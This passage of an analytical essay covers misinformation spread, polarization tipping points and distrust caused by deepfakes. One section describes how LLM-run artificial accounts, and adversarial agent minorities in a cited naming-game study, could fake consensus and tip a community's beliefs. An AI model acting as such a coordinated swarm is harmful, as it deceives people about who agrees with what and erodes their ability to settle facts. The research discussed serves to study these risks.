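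Later work has weakened the claim that long ties are useless for complex contagions. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, found that long ties speed up the spread if people sometimes adopt a behaviour before reaching their threshold. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, simulated people who adopt with a low probability after a few contacts and a higher one after more. In one example, three connected people with six neighbours each reach 14 others in the first step if the network is random. If it is tightly clustered, they reach only six, but more of those six hear from several sources. Even under the conditions that most favoured clustering, clustered networks spread a behaviour at least 5% better than random ones in only 22% of the combinations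 tested. So if people need to hear a falsehood from several sources before they adopt it, it spreads more slowly in many networks but is seldom confined to one close-knit group.

Complex contagions may also start at the edge of a network and spread towards its best-connected members. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) reports simulations in which most routes could carry a complex contagion in only one direction, usually this one. A celebrity has too many contacts for a few of them to sway her, but someone with four friends will find half her circle holding a belief once two of them adopt it. Researchers who track only prominent accounts could therefore miss a false belief until it was well established among less prominent ones.

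### The critical mass in a naming game

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority could overturn a group's established convention. The study recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people were paired at random, shown the same picture of a face, and asked to type a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and nobody knew how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

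The researchers then added people working for them, who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. These committed minorities made up between 15% and 35% of their groups. In the five groups where the minority was under 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end, and most of those who had switched to it earlier had gone back to the old one. In the five where it was 25% or more, between 72% and 100% were using it. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

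The researchers' model explains why the change is so sharp. Each player uses the name that would have earned most against recent partners, and the players seemed to remember about 12 of them. While everyone outside the minority still uses the old name, a player switches only if more than half of those 12 partners belonged to the minority. With random partners, the chance of that is 0.07% if the minority is 15% of the group, 0.5% if it is 21%, and 1.4% if it is 25%. Each convert makes further conversions more likely until he switches back. If the minority is smaller than the critical mass, the smallest committed group that can flip the rest, converts switch back faster than new ones arrive. Once it reaches that size, converts accumulate until using the old name loses money.

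The experiment had ten small groups, which is enough to show that such a tipping point can exist among people but too few to determine its size. Earlier theory had put the critical mass at 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or 40%. Centola and colleagues expect the 25% figure to vary from one setting to another. In their model, it takes a larger minority to sway people with longer memories, but still well below half.

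Choosing a name differs from believing a fact. No name for the face was correct, and the players' only reason to use one was that other people did. Someone deciding whether a vaccine causes infertility can ask a doctor, and she isn't fined for disagreeing with a stranger. People also care about some of their beliefs, whereas the players had no attachment to a name they had made up minutes earlier. When the researchers gave their simulated players a bias towards the old convention, a slightly larger minority still succeeded in changing it, but a mild bias in a simulation is a poor model of religious or political loyalty.

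Other parts of public knowledge do resemble the game. What others do heavily influences which newspapers it is respectable to quote, whether it is rude to ask a friend for a source, and which opinions are safe to voice at work. A university news release, the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, similarly distinguishes changing people's underlying beliefs, which can be hard, from changing what behaviour they see as acceptable. The experiment is better evidence of possible tipping points in people's habits of checking and trusting than in their belief in a particular falsehood. Those habits may matter more in the long run, since a society that keeps them can correct individual falsehoods.

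### Thresholds that only pooled data show

Researchers usually can't run experiments on how beliefs and behaviour spread, so they compare how quickly people join in groups with different numbers of adopters. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that it can be wrong to infer from these comparisons that people wait for a critical number of peers, even if people in groups with eight adopters join far faster than people in groups with four.

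In one of their examples, all groups have 20 members, and behaviour spreads within each by simple contagion. A non-adopter takes up a behaviour at a rate of λ × i, where i is the number of adopters in her group. Each extra adopter therefore raises the rate by the same amount, λ, so nobody has a threshold. Adopters drop out over time. Groups differ in λ, perhaps because some are more credulous than others. It ranges from 0.01 to 10, and low values are far more common than high ones.

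Now suppose that a researcher can see how many adopters each group has but not its λ. She pools all the groups with the same number of adopters and works out how much each adopter adds on average. The formula that Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues derive gives these results:

| Adopters in the group | Average rate that each adopter adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3.4 |
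| 8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 |

The seventh adopter seems to have more than a hundred times the effect of the fifth. But the pooled data mix sceptical groups, where the behaviour spreads weakly, with credulous ones, where it spreads strongly. In sceptical groups, adopters drop out faster than they recruit others, so these groups almost never reach seven adopters, and almost all the groups that do are credulous. As the researcher moves down the table, she is increasingly comparing sceptical groups with credulous ones, though she thinks she is following one group as it gains adopters. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data disappears or reverses within each subgroup.

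Pooled data from different groups can show a threshold even when influence within each group follows the opposite pattern. In one example, each additional adopter in a group has less influence than the one before, but the pooled data still show a threshold at about nine adopters. An unobserved second contagion can have a similar effect. If people who already believe one conspiracy theory accept another more easily, the second will tend to have more believers in groups where the first is common, so it will seem to spread faster as it grows.

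The artefact matters for policy because the pooled curve misleads people about what to do, even though it correctly describes the whole population near the point where a contagion can just sustain itself and may give good forecasts there. A platform that believed the table might try to keep every group below six adopters. In a sceptical group, a seventh adopter would change little, and in a credulous one, the platform would have to work constantly against strong spread to hold the number at five. The platform would achieve more with the same effort by reducing spread in the credulous groups, for example by limiting how easily their members can forward messages.

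Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues analysed no data on real rumours, so their result doesn't show that any particular published threshold is wrong. They recommend experiments inside individual groups, and statistical methods that allow different groups to follow different rules. Researchers can, in principle, tell simple and complex contagion apart. Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, simulated both kinds and tried to identify which one had made each person adopt, using only the adoption times of that person and their neighbours. In the simplest setting they were right 90% of the time on average. Governments would most want an answer for falsehoods that spread fast, but when both kinds of contagion spread fast, accuracy fell to about 55%, little better than chance.

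### Measuring thresholds directly

A more direct approach is to ask people what they would do at each level of adoption by others. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) did this in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, with 399 people playing for real money. Participants could take a sure 100 points or "adopt a product" by drawing a ball from an urn of 40, earning 300 points for a blue ball and nothing for an orange one. For every product, they decided whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did. In 93% of cases, the answers fitted a single threshold or a consistent refusal, so people do have thresholds, at least in this task.

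The researchers varied how good the product looked, by making either 90% or 50% of the visible balls blue, and how uncertain its quality was, by hiding the colours of some balls. When all the balls were visible, people who adopted the better product needed 0.3 adopting peers on average, and those who adopted the worse one needed 1.8. Hiding half the balls raised the average for the better product to 1.6. It also raised the share of people whose decision depended on what their peers did, from 14% to 58%.

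If the same holds for claims about the world, information pollution could leave more people unable to check a claim. They would go by what others believe, so a cascade could reach more people. But they would also wait until more others believed the claim, so fewer cascades would start. In simulations that used the participants' actual thresholds, the better product often spread widely, even with half its balls hidden, but the worse one hardly spread at all. The main concern would then be appealing rumours in a confusing environment. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment with coloured balls, and Lazzaro and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for behaviour that is public, moral or tied to identity.

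The experiment also shows that thresholds can change. A warning signal based on last year's distribution of thresholds could be out of date after one confusing news event.

### When some of the peers are machines

All of these models assume that the people someone sees are real. Artificial accounts can supply the apparent sources that complex contagion requires, and one operator can control the accounts of all three acquaintances who confirm a bizarre story. Waiting for several sources then fails as a rough check on falsehood, because the sources are not independent.

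The bell-curve crowd shows how little help might be needed. Take 100 people whose thresholds average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, so that about one of them acts without any outside push. Add artificial participants whom the others cannot tell from real ones:

| Artificial participants | Real people who join, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Nearly 100 |

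The first three have effects that a survey would probably miss, and the fourth tips the crowd. Removing all four afterwards doesn't reverse the change, because by then the real people sustain it among themselves. The numbers come from an idealized crowd in which everyone sees everyone else and nobody doubts the newcomers, so they show only what the mechanism can do.

In the naming game, the committed minority had to be about a quarter of the group. An operator would need one artificial account for every three real people to reach that share, or 1,000 accounts in a forum with 3,000 regular members. Paying people to run that many accounts convincingly is expensive. The Chinese government seems to have tried something similar with human posters. Centola and colleagues cite research on the "50 Cent Party", small groups with government incentives to join social media discussions anonymously and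 steer them towards national pride and away from grievances. Language models make this labour much cheaper. They are also well suited to acting as a committed minority, because an account with a fixed instruction doesn't drift back to the majority view. Costello and colleagues found that people were reluctant to post falsehoods a chatbot had talked them into, but an operator can post those falsehoods through artificial accounts instead.

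Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of language-model agents play the naming game, trying to match names in pairs much as the human players had. The agents settled on shared names without central direction, and a large enough committed minority of adversarial agents could then impose a new name on the rest. The experiment shows that critical mass occurs in populations of AI agents, which matters if such agents come to exchange information on people's behalf. It did not test how people respond to artificial peers.

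Extending this to human society is still a projection. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 policy article in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues, describes swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the responses they get. It warns that such swarms could infiltrate communities and create a false appearance of agreement, but it reports no experiment in which a swarm changed what a community believed. The most informative test would add artificial accounts to the groups in a study like Centola's and have participants answer a factual question they could check, rather than agree on a name.

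Such a test would also need to vary how strongly participants suspect that others are not genuine. Participants in the naming game had no reason to think that anyone was working for the researchers. People who know that many accounts are artificial may give less weight to agreement among strangers, so an operator would need more accounts to influence them. They may also give less weight to real strangers, including three unconnected witnesses who are telling the truth.

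## Polarization that may not reverse

People who can't tell real strangers from artificial ones may fall back on the people and outlets they already trust. In a society split into hostile camps, each camp trusts different sources, so a correction from the other side does little good. This is an epistemic harm even if people believe no more falsehoods than before, because the society has lost a way to settle factual disputes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Americans' trust in advice about masks and vaccines depended on whether their own party supported it, according to *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*.

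Opposing camps may be in constant contact. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, separated friendly from hostile exchanges in debates on Twitter, now called X. They argue that hostility towards the other side defines an echo chamber. People in an echo chamber may regularly see their opponents' evidence and reject it because of its source.

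Political scientists distinguish ideological polarization, in which people's views on separate issues line up and grow more extreme, from affective polarization, in which the two sides dislike and distrust each other. Affective polarization does more direct damage to public knowledge. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) simulates affective polarization and finds two stable regimes with a sharp transition between them. In one, group identities are weak and people mix widely. In the other, identities are strong, groups are uniform, and facts become matters of group loyalty. Making it easier for people to seek out others like themselves pushed the simulated society into the second regime, and making it harder again did not readily reverse the change.

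### Why the way back is longer

In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) looked for the same asymmetry in ideological polarization. They simulated a body like the US Senate, with 100 members in two equal parties. Each member has a position on each of ten issues, from −1 (extreme opposition) to +1 (extreme support). Positions start at random near the middle, so at first members' views are unrelated to their party. At each step, one member responds to another from either party by moving towards or away from the other's positions on all ten issues.

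Which way she moves depends on the distance between them, D = βP + (1 − β)I. P is 0 if they belong to the same party and 1 if they don't, I is how far apart they are on the issues (from 0 to 1), and β is the strength of party identity. The chance that she moves closer is 1/(1 + e^(10(D − (1 − α)))), where α is her intolerance. If α is 0.3, she is equally likely to move closer or away at a distance of 0.7. For members of different parties with that intolerance, the formula gives these chances of moving closer:

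| Strength of party identity (β) | Parties still close on the issues (I = 0.2) | Parties far apart on the issues (I = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 10% |

While the parties are close, stronger party identity makes opponents much less likely to move closer together. Once they are far apart, removing party identity altogether raises the chance of moving closer only from 10% to 27%, because disagreement on the issues is then enough to repel them. The size of each move also favours division. At a distance of 0.8, a member who moves closer covers at most a fifth of the gap, while one who moves away can go up to four-fifths of the way to the extreme.

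In the simulations, polarization therefore follows one path as party identity strengthens and another as it weakens. With an intolerance of 0.1, polarization jumps when party identity passes a critical value and falls again only when party identity drops far below that value. With an intolerance of 0.3, the jump comes at a weaker party identity, and polarization persists even when party identity falls to zero, so weakening party identity alone can't reverse it. Raising and then lowering intolerance also produces hysteresis.

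The researchers then tested whether a common threat, such as a pandemic or a foreign attack, could reunite the members. They added an eleventh issue on which everyone started in full agreement, and varied its weight relative to everything else. Above a critical weight, the threat nearly always reunited the parties, even if they were almost completely polarized. Below a second, lower weight, it almost never did, even if they had barely begun to divide. Between the two, the result depended on how polarized the members were when the threat arrived, and partly on chance. With a weight of 0.45 and an extremism score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, two runs with identical settings could have opposite outcomes. When the threat failed to unite the members, their other disagreements spread to the threat itself. Macy and colleagues compare this to mask wearing, which became a sign of party loyalty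 in the United States. The assumption of full agreement at the start is optimistic, since a public that can't settle facts may not agree that a threat exists.

Macy and colleagues make no claims about their model's predictive accuracy, and they warn that its tipping points may not apply to voters or to affective polarization. *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* (Lu, Gao and Szymanski, 2019) presents an earlier model that closely reproduced 60 years of polarization in Congress. But it is a different kind of model, so its fit is not evidence for the thresholds in Macy and colleagues' model.

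The assumption that disagreement drives people apart is also questionable. Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023), in *How in-person conversations shape political polarization*, studied a German programme that paired strangers for private conversations about divisive issues. Talking with a like-minded person made views more extreme, but talking with an opponent did not. People who agree to meet an opponent are probably more tolerant than most, but if ordinary people respond similarly, real societies are closer to the model's low-intolerance settings, in which polarization is reversible.

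People may also find it harder to leave a camp than to join one. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which each person holds a set of linked beliefs and is uncomfortable when they clash. In these models, someone whose beliefs clash may adopt a coherent set from a few contacts (simple contagion), but someone who already holds a coherent set gives it up for a rival one only when many contacts hold the rival (complex contagion). This difference does not depend on whether the beliefs are true.

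### Five friends and two camps

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, proposed a different cause, an increase in the number of close friends. Their model relies on structural balance, the idea that certain three-way relationships are unstable. Having two friends who hate each other is awkward, and when three people all dislike one another, two of them can gain by teaming up.

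If everyone in a group is either a friend or an enemy of everyone else and no such trio remains, the group is either friendly throughout or split into exactly two hostile camps. This is because any member's friends must like one another, her enemies must like one another, and each of her friends must dislike each of her enemies. A society that removes all its awkward trios can therefore end up completely polarized.

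A news article by Petrova (2026), *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division*, describes the simulation. Each person has a yes-or-no stance on several topics. Two connected people are friends if they agree on most topics and enemies if they don't. The program picks a person, flips one of her stances, and checks whether she now agrees more with her friends and less with her enemies. If so, she keeps the new stance; otherwise, she usually goes back to the old one. The researchers repeated this with different average numbers of close ties.

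When people had few ties, small circles of friends agreed among themselves, but society as a whole kept a mix of views. At about five ties per person, the circles abruptly merged into two camps of roughly equal size, with nearly identical views inside each camp and opposite views between them. Reuniting the camps required cutting the number of ties far below five.

The researchers then gave 2% of the people extreme opinions that never changed. With these influencers present, polarization began earlier, at about 4.5 ties, but grew gradually. Real societies have plenty of influencers, so the version of the model without a jump is more realistic. A gradual transition normally has no hysteresis, so this kind of polarization might be easier to undo. Artificial accounts with fixed instructions resemble these influencers, and in this model they would make polarization start earlier without making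 it sudden. In the naming game, by contrast, a committed minority produced the sudden change.

### Whether people gained close friends

To compare the model with the real world, the team combined 30 surveys of more than 57,000 people in Europe and the United States. The average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025), a release from the three researchers' institute in Vienna. To measure polarization, they used more than 27,000 completed Pew Research Center surveys. Between 1999 and 2017, the share of Americans with consistently liberal views rose from 14% to 31%, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6% to 16%. Thurner places the sudden part of the increase between 2008 and 2010, when smartphones and social media were spreading.

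The match is inexact. Petrova puts the model's threshold at about five ties, or 4.5 with influencers, both above the 2024 average of 4.1. Complexity Science Hub puts it between three and four. Society has yet to reach the threshold by Petrova's figures, but passed it years ago by the Hub's. The polarization figures also cover only the United States, while the friendship figures combine two continents. Many things changed around 2008, including the economy, so two series rising together once is weak evidence that one caused the other.

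Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026) dispute the friendship figures in *More social interactions, more polarization? The evidence is not there*, a letter to the journal that published the study. Thurner and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

Friendship surveys have misled researchers before. The Society Pages (2008) reported that Americans named an average of 2.94 people with whom they discussed important matters in 1985, and 2.08 in 2004. The share who named nobody rose from about 10% to about 25%. Fischer, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that this apparent surge in isolation was probably an artefact, because other data contradicted it and the preceding questions may have tired respondents. If a survey's design can lower the average by almost one friend, it might also account for part of a rise of 1.9.

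Surveys also differ in what they count. A Dutch survey tabulated in the online textbook chapter *Chapter 4 Theory* recorded at most five confidants per person and found an average of 1.79. A survey that asks how many close friends someone has, with no upper limit, could easily get a higher number from the same person. Suppose the first kind of survey always averages 1.8 and the second always averages 5. If the second kind supplies 10% of the answers in 2000 and 70% in 2024, the combined average rises from 2.1 to 4.0, even though people have no more friends on average. These numbers are invented, and the 30 surveys may not have this problem, but researchers need to compare answers to the same question to avoid it.

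Some of the growth in people's close social circles may be real. *All in the family* (Compernolle et al., 2025), which used a survey of 5,269 older Americans, found that the circles with whom they discuss important matters have grown and include fewer relatives. This doesn't establish that close circles have doubled among adults in general.

### Acquaintances and status

The physicist Piotr Górski and three colleagues, including Michael Macy, have offered a rival explanation that doesn't require more close friends. In an interview in Science in Poland's *Connected but divided*, Górski says that social media has mainly added weak ties, such as those between loose acquaintances or between influencers and followers. Status, or who ranks higher, matters more in weak ties. The team compared about 30 social networks and found that status played a bigger role where more of the ties were weak. Vaccario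 and colleagues report that in the team's simulations, once status had become the dominant influence, giving it more weight increased polarization.

This evidence compares networks at one time, which is a poor guide to how a whole society changed over 20 years. Górski's team measures polarization by how often groups of three people divide into hostile camps, whereas the Pew surveys measure whether a person's opinions are consistently liberal or conservative. The two explanations may therefore partly concern different things. The rival explanation also doesn't rule out a sudden change, since Vaccario and colleagues describe a related model in which adding status produces a jump.

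The two accounts make different predictions. If close friends drive polarization, countries should polarize when they reach about the same average number of close friends per person, whatever the year, and a country where that number stays flat should not polarize. If acquaintances drive it, polarization should follow the number of acquaintances even where the number of close friends holds steady. To test these predictions, researchers would need to ask the same people in several countries the same questions over many years about their close friends, acquaintances and politics.

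Following individuals over time would also show which change came first, because polarization affects friendships. Güngör and Ditto (2026), in *Political breakups*, found that 37% of Americans reported losing a relationship over political differences, most often a friendship.

### What a tipping point in a model is worth

Small changes in assumptions can add or remove a tipping point. *Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception* (Qian and Asllani, 2025) models the spread of a new opinion. In the simplified version of the model, the share of people who hold the opinion, x, changes at the rate (b − c)x + b(a − 1)x² − abx³. Here b is how fast contact wins people over, c is how fast they drop the opinion, and a is how much repeated exposure adds to the effect of contact.

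If a is 0.5, the opinion appears when c falls below b and then spreads gradually, reaching 9% of people when c is 5% below b. If a is 2, it jumps from nobody to half the population as soon as c falls below b, and it then disappears only if c rises more than 12.5% above b. The switch from gradual to sudden spread happens at a = 1, but Qian and Asllani did not estimate a for any real opinion. Until someone does, the equation supports gradual change and a fold equally well.

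Models also differ on whether more contact increases or reduces polarization. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (Pham, Redner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which more contact increases it, but notes that many older explanations blame a lack of contact. *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* (Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues, 2025) found that group discussions can strongly increase polarization in sparse networks and reduce it when everyone is connected to everyone.

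A government that acted on the wrong model could do harm. Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, simulated a platform that temporarily weakens users' influence on one another, for example by hiding some posts. The two camps disappeared, but most users ended up with strong opinions on the same side, which nobody had chosen in advance, and they stayed there after the platform restored normal contact.

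Several teams have found hysteresis in simulated opinion, which shows that it follows from plausible assumptions about how people influence one another. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the models share the assumption that people are drawn to those who resemble them. Direct evidence would come from a society in which the supposed cause rose and then fell. Thurner's team used data in which the number of close friends rises, so the data can't show whether polarization would come back down by the same path. For now, the models are a good reason for governments to measure how people react to opponents and to corrections from the other side, but they don't provide a reliable threshold, such as five close friends, to watch for.

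## When fakes make people doubt genuine evidence

People in a polarized society reject evidence because of who supplies it, and they may also reject it because someone could have made it with AI. A viewer who can't tell fake videos from genuine ones has to treat them alike, so the more common she thinks fakes are, the less she trusts any video. This loss of confidence in both true and false material is called generalized distrust, and it differs from better discernment, which would lower belief only in false material.

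Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed people 18 genuine and 18 AI-generated videos. On average, people classified 60% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If someone with 60% accuracy on both kinds watched 100 videos, 10 of them fake, she would judge 6 of the fakes and 36 of the 90 genuine videos to be fake. Six out of every seven videos she rejected would be genuine.

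Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that as AI-made material becomes common and hard to recognize, societies may rationally stop giving weight to digital evidence at all, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. He calls the added burden of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax". Companies that receive AI-generated expense receipts, for example, have to replace a quick glance with automated checks, which also inconvenience honest employees. He expects institutions to spend more on verification, corrections to take longer, and public figures to deny genuine evidence more often. He doesn't measure these trends, and his account is as consistent with a burden that rises steadily with the number of fakes as with a sudden collapse in trust.

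### The market for lemons

*A Market for Lemons?* (2024), a paper about AI in research on entrepreneurship, restates the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. The seller of a used car knows whether it is good, but the buyer doesn't, so she offers a price that reflects the average car. If a good car is worth more than that to its owner, he keeps it, and eventually only bad cars, known as lemons, are for sale.

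Suppose buyers value a good car at $10,000 and a lemon at $2,000, and owners won't sell a good car for less than $8,000. If 20% of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $8,400 to buyers, and good cars still sell. If 30% are lemons, the average car is worth $7,600, and owners of good cars won't sell. Buyers who realize this will offer only $2,000.

Ferrara doesn't cite Akerlof, but Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, describe Ferrara's paradox as a market failure, caused by verification requiring far more resources than fabrication. The comparison with Akerlof's used cars suggests that doubt may also reduce the supply of genuine evidence. A reporter may spend months on an investigation, and a bystander may take a risk by publishing what she filmed, in return for the audience's belief and attention. If audiences discount their work because of the fakes, some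 of them will stop. Fakes then make up a larger share of what remains, and audiences discount it further. Ferrara describes the discounting but not the withdrawal, which a fold depends on.

### Fakes with and without feedback

A small model with invented numbers shows why. Genuine output starts at 1, fake output is k, and f is the fake share of all output. People accept evidence as long as f is below their personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0% and 50%. The share of people who accept evidence is then 1 − 2f, which falls to zero when half of all output is fake.

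The table gives this share in three situations. In the first, genuine output stays at 1. In the second, genuine output equals acceptance, so if 70% of people accept evidence, 70% of the original output remains. In the third, half of the genuine producers keep producing at the same level regardless of acceptance, and the other half respond as in the second situation.

| Fake output (k) | Genuine output fixed | Genuine producers leave as acceptance falls | Half of them never leave |
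|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 74% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.17 | 71% | 46% | 66% |
| 0.18 | 69% | 0% | 64% |
| Back down to 0.10 | 82% | 0% | 80% |

When genuine output is fixed, acceptance falls smoothly as fakes increase. When producers leave, genuine output g has to satisfy g² − (1 − k)g + k = 0, which has no solution once k exceeds 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172. Above that value, the only steady state has nobody accepting evidence and nobody supplying genuine evidence. Fakes are equally numerous in both columns, so the fold comes from the feedback. After the collapse, cutting fake output back to 0.10 has no effect, because only fakes are left. Somebody would have to bring genuine output back above 13% of its original level before it could recover by itself.

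The fold disappears if half of the genuine producers never leave, but a small one remains if only a quarter never leave. In that case, acceptance falls gradually to about 15%, drops to zero when fake output reaches 0.27, and recovers once fake output is below 0.25. The danger therefore depends mainly on how many genuine producers would leave.

### How much of the web AI writes

Nobody seems to have measured the share of fakes in the evidence people see. The closest figures are counts of web pages with AI-written text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detector on nearly half a million English-language pages (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026). Visokay's team combined two detectors and corrected for each one's errors.

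| What the researchers counted | Date | Share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crawlable pages, corrected | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only pages, corrected | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language pages, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release, uncorrected | July 2026 | Over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
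| Newly published English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |

The 33% and 10% estimates cover much the same part of the web a month apart, so the method greatly affects the result. The two estimates for new pages are closer to each other. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, where Bestvater's team works, and those pages may not be typical.

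The counts all show the share rising. On .com sites, Bestvater's detector flagged 1.1% of pages in the second half of 2022, 3.8% in the first half of 2024 and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Growth in AI's share of new pages may have paused, though. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, in which AI's share of new English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even so, the share of the whole web would keep rising for some time as new pages accumulate. American government and university sites have changed much less, with AI text on about 6% of pages, compared with 29.5% on .com sites.

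These shares don't measure f, because an AI-written page can be accurate and a person can fake a document by hand. Dolezal's team compared 33 monthly samples and found no sign that months with more AI text had more false statements. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could be due to chance. Yet most of the American adults they surveyed believed the spread of AI text was exposing them to more falsehoods.

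That gap matters because people react to the share of fakes they believe exists. In the model, if everybody assumes there are twice as many fakes as there are, the actual output of fakes needed to reach the tipping point halves, to about 0.086. Alarming reports about fakes could therefore push the public past the tipping point with no increase in fakes.

### Doubt after an encounter with fakes

Seeing AI-generated material can make people doubt genuine material. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) had 100 people watch either AI-generated or human-made videos, then showed all of them human-made ones. Those who had started with AI-generated videos were more doubtful about the genuine ones and less confident in their own judgement, even though the researchers had clearly told them which videos were AI-generated.

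Not knowing which items are AI-made seems to matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people rated AI-written content lower when they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human work. This is close to the lemons problem, since the lower ratings arise when people can't tell the two kinds of work apart.

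Labels meant to help people tell fake content from genuine content can also make them doubt what is genuine. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, summarizes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label lowered trust in headlines even when they were true or a person had written them. The effect may be limited to the labeled item. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults, labels made an item seem less accurate but had little effect on support for the policy it presented or on general concern about misinformation.

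*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments with fake videos of someone appearing to admit guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist made people judge the person less guilty, even though it did not make them more likely to think the video was a deepfake. When a warning identified the particular video as fake, the video still influenced people, including some who said they believed the warning. The general warning would presumably weaken a genuine confession too, though the experiments did not test that.

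Few studies have tested whether fakes make people doubt genuine evidence. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, found eight studies in which deepfakes measurably affected beliefs. Only two of those concerned beliefs about authentic information, and one of them found that deepfakes increased mistrust of news on social media.

### The liar's dividend

Dishonest people can exploit this doubt to escape blame. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version emphasized how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's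 opponents.

Against written reports, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with saying nothing, and the second raised it by 0.21. In the 2021 experiment that also tested video, the claims cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to about 33%. Opposition also softened among supporters of the other party. The claims were much less effective against video. Two experiments tested two versions each, and only one of the four claims about a video helped, by 0.14 standard deviations.

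These gains came from a single statement, but they may have little to do with AI. Claims of fakery did no better, within the margin of error, than a denial that didn't mention fakes. They also didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of fakery than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. In a further experiment, the team found that fact-checking could remove the liar's gain, so one lie does not seem to do lasting damage if somebody answers it. Repeated lies may do more damage, but the team did not test them.

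Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger dividend for video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, supposedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, politicians who lied were rated 4.2 on average, and those who apologized 3.0. Only about a sixth of that gap came from people believing the clip was fake. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by admitting to drunkenness, and the study did not include a politician who stayed silent for comparison.

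More worryingly, people who read the apology were still unsure whether one of the two clips was genuine, even though the politician had admitted everything. They rated it 4.1 on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant genuine, 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated.

Outside the laboratory, liars face more sceptical audiences. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the replies to a tweet in which Ardol, a Sudanese politician, said that AI had produced a recording of him. Most commenters rejected his claim because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI couldn't imitate. Some told him he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. Both arguments weaken as the technology improves and fakes become cheap enough to make of almost anybody.

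### When readers turn to known sources

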